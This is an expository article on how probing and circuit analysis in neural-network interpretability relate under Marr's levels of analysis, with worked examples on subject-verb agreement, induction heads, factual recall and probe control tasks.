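# Marr's Levels and the Relation Between Probing and Circuit Analysis in Neural Networks

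## What Marr's levels, probes and circuits are

Probing and circuit analysis are two ways of studying what happens inside an artificial neural network. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, from the numbers the network computes while processing that input. Circuit analysis traces which parts of the network produce a given output and what each part contributes. Researchers apply both to language models, which are networks that predict how a text continues, and disagree about how the two kinds of finding fit together. One proposal sorts the findings using a scheme from cognitive science, the three levels of analysis of David Marr, who worked on human and machine vision.

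### Marr's three levels

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) explained the levels with the example of a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what problem the register solves and why that is the right problem. The register adds, rather than multiplies, because of what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, two piles paid for separately cost the same as one, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition, and they come from the shop rather than the machine. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, note that most commentators have kept Marr's "what" and neglected his "why".

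The representation and algorithm level describes how a system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it uses to turn one into the other. Addition, for example, can be done with many different representations and steps. The number 37 is written 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. To add 37 and 25 in decimal, one adds the rightmost digits to get 12, writes 2, carries 1, and ends with 62. The same procedure works in binary, except that one carries whenever a column exceeds 1, so 100101 plus 11001 gives 111110. It doesn't work with Roman numerals, because they have no columns to carry between. The choice of algorithm therefore depends on the choice of representation. The representation also makes some facts easier to see than others, so it is easy to recognize powers of 10 in decimal and powers of 2 in binary.

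The implementation level is how the representations and steps are physically realised, for example in gears or silicon. A child adding with pencil and paper may use the same algorithm that a cash register carries out with wires and transistors.

All three levels describe the whole register. Bechtel and Shagrir stress that they are levels of analysis, which differ from levels of organisation, where a gear sits below the machine that contains it. Marr thought the levels constrain one another only loosely, so some phenomena need an explanation at just one or two of them. For example, the eye's physical mechanisms largely explain the afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb.

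He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who want neural network researchers to adopt Marr's levels, apply them to grammar. A claim at the computational level is that a model can complete sentences grammatically. A claim at the algorithmic level is that it first locates the subject, then identifies the subject's number, and then picks the matching verb. A claim at the implementation level is that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number. Others would divide the levels differently, and researchers disagree about which level circuits belong to.

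### How a network turns input into activations

Most current language models are transformers. The input to a transformer is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model begins by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a stream that runs through the model at each token's position. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. If x₀ is a token's starting vector, the vector that leaves the last layer is

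x_final = x₀ + (the outputs of all attention heads) + (the outputs of all MLPs)

The model converts x_final into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

Attention heads move information between positions. For position i, a head computes an attention weight A_ij for each position j up to and including i, and its output at i is

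h_i = Σ_j A_ij · W x_j

where W is a matrix that the head acquired in training. The attention weights determine where the information comes from, and W determines what the head copies. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) work on each position separately and consist of many simple units, the neurons.

An activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes at an internal point while processing an input. Unlike a trained network's parameters, its activations change with every word. Even a small model has a great many. Pythia-1b, which Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, has a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide and 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons. That is about 131,000 neurons, each with its own activation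 at every token.

### How a probe works

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys", although the singular noun "cabinet" is closer to it. A model that gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" cannot be matching the verb to the last noun. It must have stored the subject's number somewhere, and a probe is a way to look for that information.

To build one, a researcher runs many sentences of this kind through the network and saves an activation from each, for instance the vector at the word just before the verb. Each vector gets a label, "singular" or "plural", according to the subject. The researcher then fits a small classifier to the labelled vectors while leaving the network itself untouched. A linear probe, the simplest common kind, computes

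p(plural) = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts only w and b. The score is the probe's accuracy on sentences that it did not see in training. The choice of sentences matters as much as the formula. If the last noun always had the same number as the subject, a probe could score perfectly by picking up the number of the last noun, and nobody could tell the difference.

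In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) probed for grammatical number in an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward. They ran 1,000 sentences, each with five words between subject and verb, through a two-layer model, saved the activations of ten of its components at every word, and trained a separate probe for each component. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. On sentences where the LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, the probe on the upper layer's memory cell averaged 91% across word positions, compared with 76% for the lower layer's. On sentences where the LSTM gave the wrong form the higher probability, these averages fell to 65% and 58%. Number was therefore easier to recover from the upper layer, and harder to recover when the network got the verb wrong. We would expect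 this pattern if the network relied on the information, but it is still a correlation.

A good score shows that the property is encoded, or decodable, in the activations, meaning that a particular kind of probe can recover it. The kind must be stated because a linear probe can recover only what lies along a direction in the space of activations, just as a decimal numeral makes powers of 10 easy to recognize but not powers of 2. More flexible probes can recover more, but they can also learn the task themselves. In an extreme case from *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024), a language model that writes captions from the output of a frozen image network is, formally, a very powerful probe of that network. Its fluent captions are weak evidence that the image network contains anything like a sentence.

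A network may encode information without using it. Information counts as used if changing it changes the network's output in the way its content predicts. For example, changing an encoded plural to a singular should move the network's output from "are" to "is". *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) observes that most probing studies of grammatical number leave open whether the encoded information is used.

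### What a circuit is

Circuit analysis starts from a model's components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) treats a model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, MLPs or single neurons, depending on how much detail the researcher wants, and the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph that carries out an identifiable operation or behaviour. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. An automated search for the circuit behind this behaviour kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges.

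The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a language model predicts "ley". Suppose for simplicity that the model splits the surname into two tokens, "Durs" and "ley". The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies over the identity of the token there. The stream at the first "ley" now carries the information "preceded by Durs". In the later layer, at the final "Durs", an induction head compares the current token with the "preceded by" information at each earlier position. The match is strongest at the first "ley", so the head attends there, copies "ley", and raises that token's score as the next token.

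Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in two-layer transformers without MLPs. It did not appear in one-layer models, since an induction head depends on information written by an earlier layer. The rule is that A followed by B makes B more likely after the next A, whatever A and B are. It also works on strings of random tokens, which make a clean test because they have no grammar or meaning that could help a model predict the next token. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) still uses repeated random tokens to identify induction heads.

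In large models, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025) found a further set of heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens and work in parallel with the heads just described. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

### Ablation and activation patching

Disabling a component in this way is called ablation. A researcher records how strongly the network favours the right answer, then sets the component's output to zero or to its average over many inputs and measures the change. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) removed heads one at a time from small models and measured in-context learning, defined as how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near its beginning. In small models without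 MLPs, almost all of that improvement seemed to come from induction heads. They had no ablations for their largest models and relied mainly on correlations there.

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. For the agreement sentence it goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and record how far it prefers "are" to "is".
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" and save one activation, for example a single head's output at "cabinet".
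3. Run the plural sentence again, overwrite that head's output with the saved one, and let the rest of the computation proceed as usual.
4. Compare the preference for "are" with the one recorded at the start.

If the preference moves towards "is", the head's output carries information that affects the choice of verb. That information very probably concerns number, because the two sentences differ only in the subject's number. Ablation is less informative, because it shows that a component matters but not what it contributes. Replacing an activation with zero or an average may also put the network into a state that no real sentence would produce. Conmy and colleagues, who credit this second objection to a 2022 paper by Chan and colleagues, prefer to copy in activations from real inputs because, they say, more interpretability projects had done it that way. They do this edge by edge, working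 backwards from the output, and discard every edge that makes no appreciable difference. The remaining edges form the candidate circuit, and the researcher still has to work out what each part does.

Yao and colleagues traced the agreement example to single neurons. Their circuit in Pythia-1b has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject pass its number along, the head carries it to the word before the verb, and eight neurons there influence the choice of verb form. The intact model favoured the right verb by odds of about 32 to 1, averaged on a log scale. Replacing the circuit's activations with average values cut that to about 2 to 1. Patching in its activations from the sentence with the opposite subject made the model favour the wrong verb by about 10 to 1. These are large effects for so few components in a model of that size. However, the researchers chose and pruned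 the neurons partly by hand, and they do not regard the circuit as complete, because at least one other head also carries some of the signal.

### Two research traditions

Probing developed mainly in academic research on language processing. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) traces the agreement test to 2016 work by Tal Linzen and colleagues, and describes separate studies from about the same time that trained "diagnostic classifiers", an earlier name for probes. Circuit analysis came to language models somewhat later, from a project to reverse-engineer image-recognition networks. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, compared their work to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

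Researchers in the two traditions now often study the same behaviour, sometimes in the same model, and their results can be closely related. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports an attention head that writes the subject's number along a single direction, and the components that respond to that direction promote "are" at one end and "is" at the other. Linear probes are designed to find directions like this one. If a probe finds number in the activations at "cabinet", and a circuit analysis finds the components that choose "are", are these two explanations of the verb or two parts of one explanation?

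## The case for treating probing and circuit analysis as complementary

On the complementary view, probing and circuit analysis each give half of an explanation. A probe that finds the subject's number at "cabinet" shows what the network represents there, and a circuit that produces the verb "are" shows what the network does with that information. Davies and Khakzar provide the categories for this view, and a group of neuroscientists and AI researchers provides its best worked example.

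### From behaviourism to the inside of the network

Davies and Khakzar begin with the history of psychology. In the 1950s most academic psychologists were behaviourists, who explained what people do as responses to stimuli and left mental states out. This approach didn't explain language learning, problem-solving or working memory well, and in the 1960s cognitive psychologists began to explain these through mental representations and the processes that act on them.

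Davies and Khakzar argue that machine learning is ready for the same change. Much of the earlier work on explaining networks dealt only with inputs and outputs. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's answer, and a counterfactual explanation describes how the image would have to differ for the answer to change. Davies and Khakzar don't want to abandon such work, since a hospital still needs to know why a model gave a patient a particular result. Their phrase "complementary rather than competing" in fact refers to explanations based on a network's behaviour and explanations based on its internals.

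Davies and Khakzar then divide work on the inside of networks into semantic and algorithmic interpretation. Semantic interpretation is the study of which properties a network has learned to represent and use. Algorithmic interpretation is the study of which operations the network performs on those representations, and what algorithm those operations form. These are the two halves of Marr's representation and algorithm level. Davies and Khakzar's only conclusion about how the two relate is that they can complement each other.

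Davies and Khakzar argue that without interpretation, Marr's second level applies only trivially to a neural network, even though we can inspect every number in it. One could correctly call the activation vectors the representations and the whole computation from input to output the algorithm, but this description would be the same whether the model was choosing a verb or naming a capital city. An earlier paper by Hamrick and Mohamed applied Marr's levels to training instead, treating the learning algorithm as the "algorithm" and the choice of architecture and software as the "implementation". That may help someone design a network, but it doesn't describe what the trained network represents or which steps it has learned.

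### How Davies and Khakzar sort the methods

Semantic interpretation includes four families of methods. In one of them, optimization and search, a researcher picks one neuron, finds or generates the inputs that activate it most, and looks for what they have in common. This works well only if each neuron represents one property, but networks often spread a property over many neurons and use one neuron for several properties.

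Structural probing is their name for the ordinary probing described above. In one influential example, researchers probed BERT, an early transformer, for several linguistic properties and compared the results across layers. Surface features of words were easiest to recover from early layers, then syntax, then meaning. The probes only measured where each property could be recovered, but some researchers concluded that BERT processes language in this order.

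Causal probing adds an intervention. In amnesic probing, a researcher trains a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and removes the direction that it relies on. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, each activation x becomes

x′ = x − (w · x) w

The researcher trains a new probe on the altered activations, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe can recover the property. The network then finishes its computation from the altered activations, and the researcher measures how much worse its predictions are. But later layers can often still recover the property, which suggests that the network also held it in a non-linear form. More powerful methods of removal can damage other information, so the researcher can't tell which loss caused the change in behaviour.

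Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ_k a_k f_k, with almost every a_k equal to zero

The autoencoder learns the directions f_k, called features, without anyone choosing the properties beforehand. People or other language models then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. One 2024 study extracted up to 34 million features from a large model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. It is unclear how many of the features are this easy to interpret. Researchers also have to repeat the naming for every new model, layer or dictionary, whereas they can reuse a labelled probing dataset.

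Circuit discovery is the only family of methods under algorithmic interpretation. Davies and Khakzar illustrate it with the induction circuit. A researcher saves the circuit's output on "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" and patches it into a run on "Thus, the argument must be val". If the circuit does what researchers believe, the model should continue "val" with "ley" rather than "id".

Probing and circuit analysis are both limited by what researchers specify in advance. A probe can find only a property that someone thought to label, so if a model sorts words by a category that no linguist has named, probes for nouns and verbs will miss it. The choice of behaviour and components limits what a circuit search can find, so a search over attention heads alone will miss whatever the MLPs do. Davies and Khakzar write that every circuit known in a full-sized language model had also required a full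 description of the algorithm beforehand. This seems too strong, because the automated search of Conmy and colleagues starts from a behaviour and a set of prompts, and the researcher works out the algorithm afterwards.

The other shared weakness is the Rashomon effect, in which conflicting explanations fit the same evidence equally well. If erasing property A and erasing property B change a model's behaviour equally, researchers can't tell from the experiment which one the model relied on. Different analyses of one behaviour can also yield different circuits, and disabling a random circuit sometimes does about as much harm as disabling the one researchers selected.

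These weaknesses are a reason to use both kinds of method. Suppose two candidate circuits have equal causal support, but only one requires the network to compute a certain intermediate quantity. Probing for that quantity then provides evidence about which circuit is right. Davies and Khakzar don't work through such a case.

### Factual recall on four tiers

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to doing so. Its framework has four tiers rather than three. Marr and Tomaso Poggio had proposed four levels in 1976, including one between the algorithm and the hardware that later versions dropped. Vilas and colleagues bring it back as a tier of primitives, the basic representations and operations that make up a system's algorithms. Their running example is factual recall, such as completing "The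 capital of France is" with "Paris".

**The computational tier.** A fact is a triple (S, R, A) of a subject, a relation and an attribute, for example (France, capital, Paris). A domain D is a set of facts. The problem is then:

- Input: (S, R, ⊥), where ⊥ marks the missing attribute
- Output: a completed triple (S, R, A) that belongs to D

This defines a capacity, not just a behaviour. A model that answered "Paris" to every question about France would complete the example correctly but get France's currency wrong. Vilas and colleagues also keep Marr's question of why a system computes what it does. For factual recall, the reason is that people expect a chatbot to give true answers, which encourages the capacity to emerge.

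**The algorithmic tier.** Many procedures would satisfy the definition, including a plain lookup table with one entry for every pair of subject and relation. The candidate that Vilas and colleagues put forward, which draws on work by Chughtai and colleagues, is called attribute extraction:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a score for its association with the subject.
2. Do the same for the relation, and again for the subject and relation together.
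3. Combine the three sets of scores.
4. Output the word with the highest combined score.

Here is how it would go with invented scores, if combining means adding:

| Source of the scores | Paris | French | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| capital | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France and capital together | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 2 |

"France" alone leaves Paris tied with French, and "capital" alone leaves it tied with London. The total separates them.

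**The tier of primitives.** Some operation has to raise the scores, and Vilas and colleagues propose a key-value memory. This is a set of paired vectors. Each key k_j detects a pattern in the input, and its partner v_j is the information that goes with the pattern:

output = Σ_j φ(k_j · x) v_j

Here x is the input vector and φ is a non-linear function that determines how strongly each pair responds. If x represents France, a key that matches France gives a large product, and the memory adds a value vector that favours "Paris" and "French". Vilas and colleagues consider this a plausible primitive because researchers have found such memories in transformers trained for different tasks, and because there are theoretical reasons to expect them.

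**The implementation tier.** The formula above is also the standard formula for an MLP layer without bias terms. The first weight matrix holds the keys, the second holds the values, and each neuron is one key-value pair. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing a model's internal parts, describes how researchers interpret a value vector by converting it into token scores, just as the model does with its final vector. A single neuron's highest-scoring tokens often include a group of related words, such as "press", "news" and "media".

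Attention layers can also implement key-value memories, so the formula doesn't determine which layers perform the computation. Vilas and colleagues suggest, as one hypothesis, that MLPs in the middle layers extract the subject's attributes at the subject's own position. This is testable. If it is true, some keys in those layers should respond strongly to the subject, the matching values should favour its attributes, and an untrained network should not show the same pattern.

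Probing and circuit analysis would both help test this. A probe can show at which layer France's attributes become recoverable at the word "France". Ablation and patching can then show whether the MLPs just before that layer added those attributes, and whether the answer depends on them. Vilas and colleagues recommend a similar order, first finding where the relevant information emerges and then looking for the function that produced it.

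### How a finding on one tier narrows the others

A result at one of Marr's levels suggests what to look for at the others and rules out some hypotheses about them. Vilas and colleagues call this mutual constraint.

The algorithm constrains the implementation. If the model uses attribute extraction, some component should respond to "capital" alone and raise the scores of capitals in general, including London, even when the question is about France. If the model used a lookup table indexed by pairs, there would be no reason to expect such a component. Someone without a hypothesis would dismiss a component that favoured London in a question about France as noise, but it would be evidence for attribute extraction.

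The implementation constrains the algorithm too. In a transformer that predicts the next token, no position receives information from later ones, so in the prompt "France's capital is", the computation at "France" cannot depend on "capital". The network can compute the scores for France alone at that position, but it must compute the scores for France and "capital" together at a later position. An algorithm therefore cannot look up only France's capital at "France" for this prompt.

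A model's architecture also constrains descriptions at the computational level. It is easy to define a problem that no transformer of a given design can solve, and such a definition cannot describe what a model of that design does, even if it fits every example tested.

Vilas and colleagues take the idea from neuroscience. Researchers had long known where the brain's speech-processing circuits were, but they understood what each part did much better once they had hypotheses about the computational steps. A lack of such hypotheses in work on factual recall may explain why editing a model where researchers had located a fact did not always have the intended effect.

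They also warn that explanations can be incomplete when they rely on words like "encode", "represent" and "produce", which sound as if they describe an activity but often take the place of a description. A typical probing result, such as "this layer encodes number", leaves out how the information got there and what reads it. A typical ablation result, such as "this head matters for agreement", leaves out what the head contributes. In each case, the other method could help to find some of what is missing.

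Vilas and colleagues assembled the example from other people's studies and ran no experiments of their own. The example shows how the tiers could constrain one another, but it doesn't establish that language models recall facts by attribute extraction.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. To explain at Marr's second level how a network produces a behaviour, one must describe both what the network represents and the steps it takes.
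2. **Probing answers the question of what the network represents, and circuit analysis answers the question of which steps it takes.**
3. Answers to different questions don't conflict merely because they differ, and neither can replace the other.
4. An answer to either question narrows the possible answers to the other.
5. Therefore a full explanation needs both, and researchers should use each to check and extend the other.

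The argument depends most on the second premise. If it is false, probing and circuit analysis may be better and worse ways of answering the same question, in which case they compete. The first premise comes from Marr, and addition shows why it is plausible, because a description of carrying is no use to someone who doesn't know whether the numerals are decimal or Roman. The third is almost a truism, and the factual recall example supports the fourth.

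Two results described by Keller and Eisenmann (2026) in *Understanding Large Language Models* make the second premise attractive. In the first, researchers trained a linear classifier on activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, and it distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. This doesn't explain why a model might still produce a falsehood. Later layers could lose the information, ignore it, or override it because of patterns learned in training, and a more accurate classifier at layer 12 would not show which. In the second, researchers traced the sequence of steps Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that it first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

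But the second example also shows that the questions are not fully separate. The researchers traced connections between features and had to work out by hand what many of the features stood for. Calling one of them "Texas" is a claim about representation. Without such labels, the circuit would show only how its parts connect, and nobody could tell from it that the model had reasoned through Texas. This supports the complementary view, because circuit researchers already depend on semantic interpretation, but it also makes it harder to assign one method neatly to each question.

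Probing faces a more serious difficulty. A probe shows what a classifier can recover, but premise 2 requires it to show what the network represents. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that between 2016 and 2019 researchers built a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but that the field still needs to consider carefully what can be concluded from its presence. Davies and Khakzar partly avoid this problem by defining semantic interpretation as the study of what a network represents and uses. Under that definition, an ordinary probe gives only part of the answer, and an intervention is needed for the rest.

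The premise is therefore most defensible when "probing" includes causal probing. Even a perfect causal probe, one that flipped the verb by changing only the encoded grammatical number, would not show how that number information got from "keys" to the word before the verb, or which components turned it into a preference for "are". Circuit analysis addresses those questions.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, ask separately whether a network solves a task, whether it represents the quantities that a textbook solution would use, and whether it uses those quantities to reach its answer. In the small transformer they studied, probing and circuit search pointed to different algorithms. A defender of the complementary view can say that the probes correctly identified what the network represented, and that the only error was inferring an algorithm from the probe results.

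### What later researchers kept and changed

The philosopher David Chalmers makes nearly the same distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He separates algorithmic interpretability, in which circuits are a main line of research, from representational interpretability, and he too thinks that work on sparse autoencoders is more about representations than algorithms. He also makes a division within representational interpretability, because a list of active concepts is not enough. "Kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". One also needs to know whether the system treats what it represents as a goal or as a belief. If Chalmers is right, probing for single properties achieves only a small part of what semantic interpretation should eventually achieve. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a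 paper on circuit discovery, also lists probing, as the study of what linguistic knowledge a model encodes, separately from the reverse engineering of its computations.

Others treat the two as successive steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes representational analysis, which maps what information a model encodes and where, followed by causal analysis, which tests whether that information matters to behaviour. It places both at Marr's implementation level. For the algorithmic level, it turns to behavioural experiments, such as asking a model to rate how similar two musical notes are. GPT-3's ratings fell as the notes moved apart and rose again at an octave, which suggests that it represents pitch as a spiral. This experiment required no access to activations, so probing is not the only way to learn about a model's representations.

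Zhang and colleagues also treat probing as preparation. They say it is good for comparing many layers and components efficiently, and that researchers use the results to shortlist candidates for causal tests. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) report in *Unboxing the Black Box* that researchers can also work in the reverse order, finding a circuit by patching and then checking it with probes. They add that many people now count probing as a mechanistic method, although it is older than the label. The division between probing and circuit analysis therefore no longer separates two research communities, if it ever did.

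Mutual constraints have had some use outside the paper that proposed them for networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face. Earlier studies had described different-looking circuits for this task, and the paper finds a more abstract solution that the circuits share. It cites Vilas and colleagues for the advice to look for what stays constant across levels, but uses their framework only in hindsight, to make sense of the earlier disagreement. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) is more formal. It defines circuits, representations and interpretations as descriptions of one network at different levels of abstraction, and proves results that connect the similarity of two networks' representations to whether the same interpretation fits both, which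 is the kind of link premise 4 needs.

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) argues that existing work either describes representations at a single point or intervenes on small parts of the network, and that neither approach directly describes how a whole layer transforms its input. This is compatible with premises 1 to 4, but it suggests that an explanation that combines probing and circuit analysis may still be incomplete.

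## The case for treating them as competitors

Few researchers say outright that probing and circuit analysis are rivals. The argument below is a reconstruction from criticisms that different people have made of one method or the other, and none of them defends all of it. It denies the second premise of the complementary case, that the two methods answer different questions. On this view, researchers use both methods to explain the same thing, such as why a model writes "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and a good explanation from one method can make the other's explanation unnecessary or show that it is false.

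Suppose a probe recovers the subject's number at "cabinet", but a circuit analysis shows that the model chooses the verb with a head that reads number directly from "keys". The probe result is still correct, but it plays no part in explaining the verb. A circuit can also be unnecessary to the explanation. If changing the encoded number always changes the verb as expected, someone could say that the model represents the subject's number and picks the matching verb, and that it doesn't matter which head carried the information.

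The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes reverse engineering as starting from components and looking for their roles. It describes concept-based methods, which include probes, as starting from roles and looking for components. Both approaches end with a claim that a certain component has a certain role, and two such claims can conflict.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models of one system for different purposes. This is a good answer to the charge that circuit details are unnecessary. Which attention head carried the subject's grammatical number matters little for predicting the verb, but it matters for repairing the model when it gets the verb wrong. Pluralism helps less when two accounts disagree about which steps the network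 takes.

### BERT and the language-processing pipeline

The best-known probing result about BERT can lead to this kind of disagreement. Older language software often worked as a pipeline. One program labelled each word's part of speech, the next worked out the grammatical structure, and later ones determined who did what to whom (semantic roles) and which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that these kinds of information appear in BERT's layers in the same order.

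They trained probes for eight tasks on a 24-layer BERT. For each task, the first probe had access only to the word embeddings at layer 0, and each later probe had access to one more layer. The contribution of layer ℓ is the improvement it brings:

Δ(ℓ) = Score(layers 0 to ℓ) − Score(layers 0 to ℓ−1)

The average layer number, weighted by these improvements, estimates the layer at which a probe first classifies an example correctly. This average was lowest for parts of speech, followed by grammatical structure, semantic roles and coreference. A second measure, based on the weight that a probe with access to every layer gave each one, showed the same trend. For many tasks, however, the improvements were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvements to easy examples that a probe can predict from shallow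 statistics.

Tenney and colleagues warn that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the network uses it, so this order may not be the order of BERT's own steps. Some of the paper's examples do suggest that it is. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. At later layers, after identifying Toronto as the thing being smoked, they labelled it as an organisation, meaning the sports team. Tenney and colleagues describe this as the model revising its decision.

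In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence for a pipeline-like separation between BERT's layers and concluded that it did not establish one. Using a probe that also accounted for token position, random seed and training round, they found stronger regularities than those based on layers.

A complementarist can blame the inference from probe results to an algorithm, as with the small transformer that Darade and Thorat studied. This is fair, but the pipeline result attracted attention largely because it seemed to show how BERT processes a sentence. Without that inference, it shows only the order in which certain probes can recover certain labels, and circuit evidence would take priority in determining the order of the processing steps. The charge still applies to anyone who uses probes alone to support a claim about processing.

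### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A high score might also reflect the probe's abilities more than the network's. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this. The real task was to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and used that label in every sentence, so "cabinet" might always count as a verb. Nothing in training would lead the network to encode these arbitrary labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which label goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

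They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large non-linear one can learn random labels nearly as well as real ones. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify. Claims that compare layers by probe score, like the one about BERT, therefore need caution.

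Control tasks have problems of their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, even though the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. It concludes that the task rewards pure memorisation and looks little like natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the language model scored 74% on a control task. This made the probe look unselective, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. One possible reason for the high score is that activations contain the identity of the word, which helps with the control task too.

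Even so, researchers can answer this charge without giving up probing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The experiment combined probes with an intervention, which is evidence against treating the two methods as outright rivals.

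### Properties that the task does not need

A selective probe can still find something that is irrelevant to the behaviour. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw ordinary data, while others saw only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help them with the task. The researchers then probed both groups for tense, using new sentences in which it varied, and ensured that the probe could not succeed by memorising particular verbs.

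For one architecture, the probe's accuracy was 82.9% on networks trained on ordinary data and 82.8% on networks trained only on the past tense, where chance was 50%. Results for subject number and object number were similar. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which were taken from an earlier model. In a related comparison, starting from random embeddings cut accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random embeddings, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the training task could have used tense.

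They also built an artificial task with strings of letters, where the right answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes predicted whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance, although the "c" was irrelevant to the answer. Smaller networks encoded it less well, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

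The most damaging charge against probing is that an ordinary probe can find information that the model might not use. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use probes to pinpoint the information a model relies on. A better probe would not help, because the information is present in the model whether or not the model uses it. Probing and circuit analysis are therefore complementary only if "probing" includes a test of use, such as an experiment that removes or swaps the encoded information.

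Ravichander and colleagues still see a purpose for ordinary probes. If another system will use a network's activations, knowing what information they contain is useful, however that information got there.

### Locating a part without explaining it

Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies identify which parts of a network matter but not what information those parts carry or what they do. Someone who sees probing and circuit analysis as complementary can accept this as a reason to combine circuit analysis with work on representation rather than replace one with the other.

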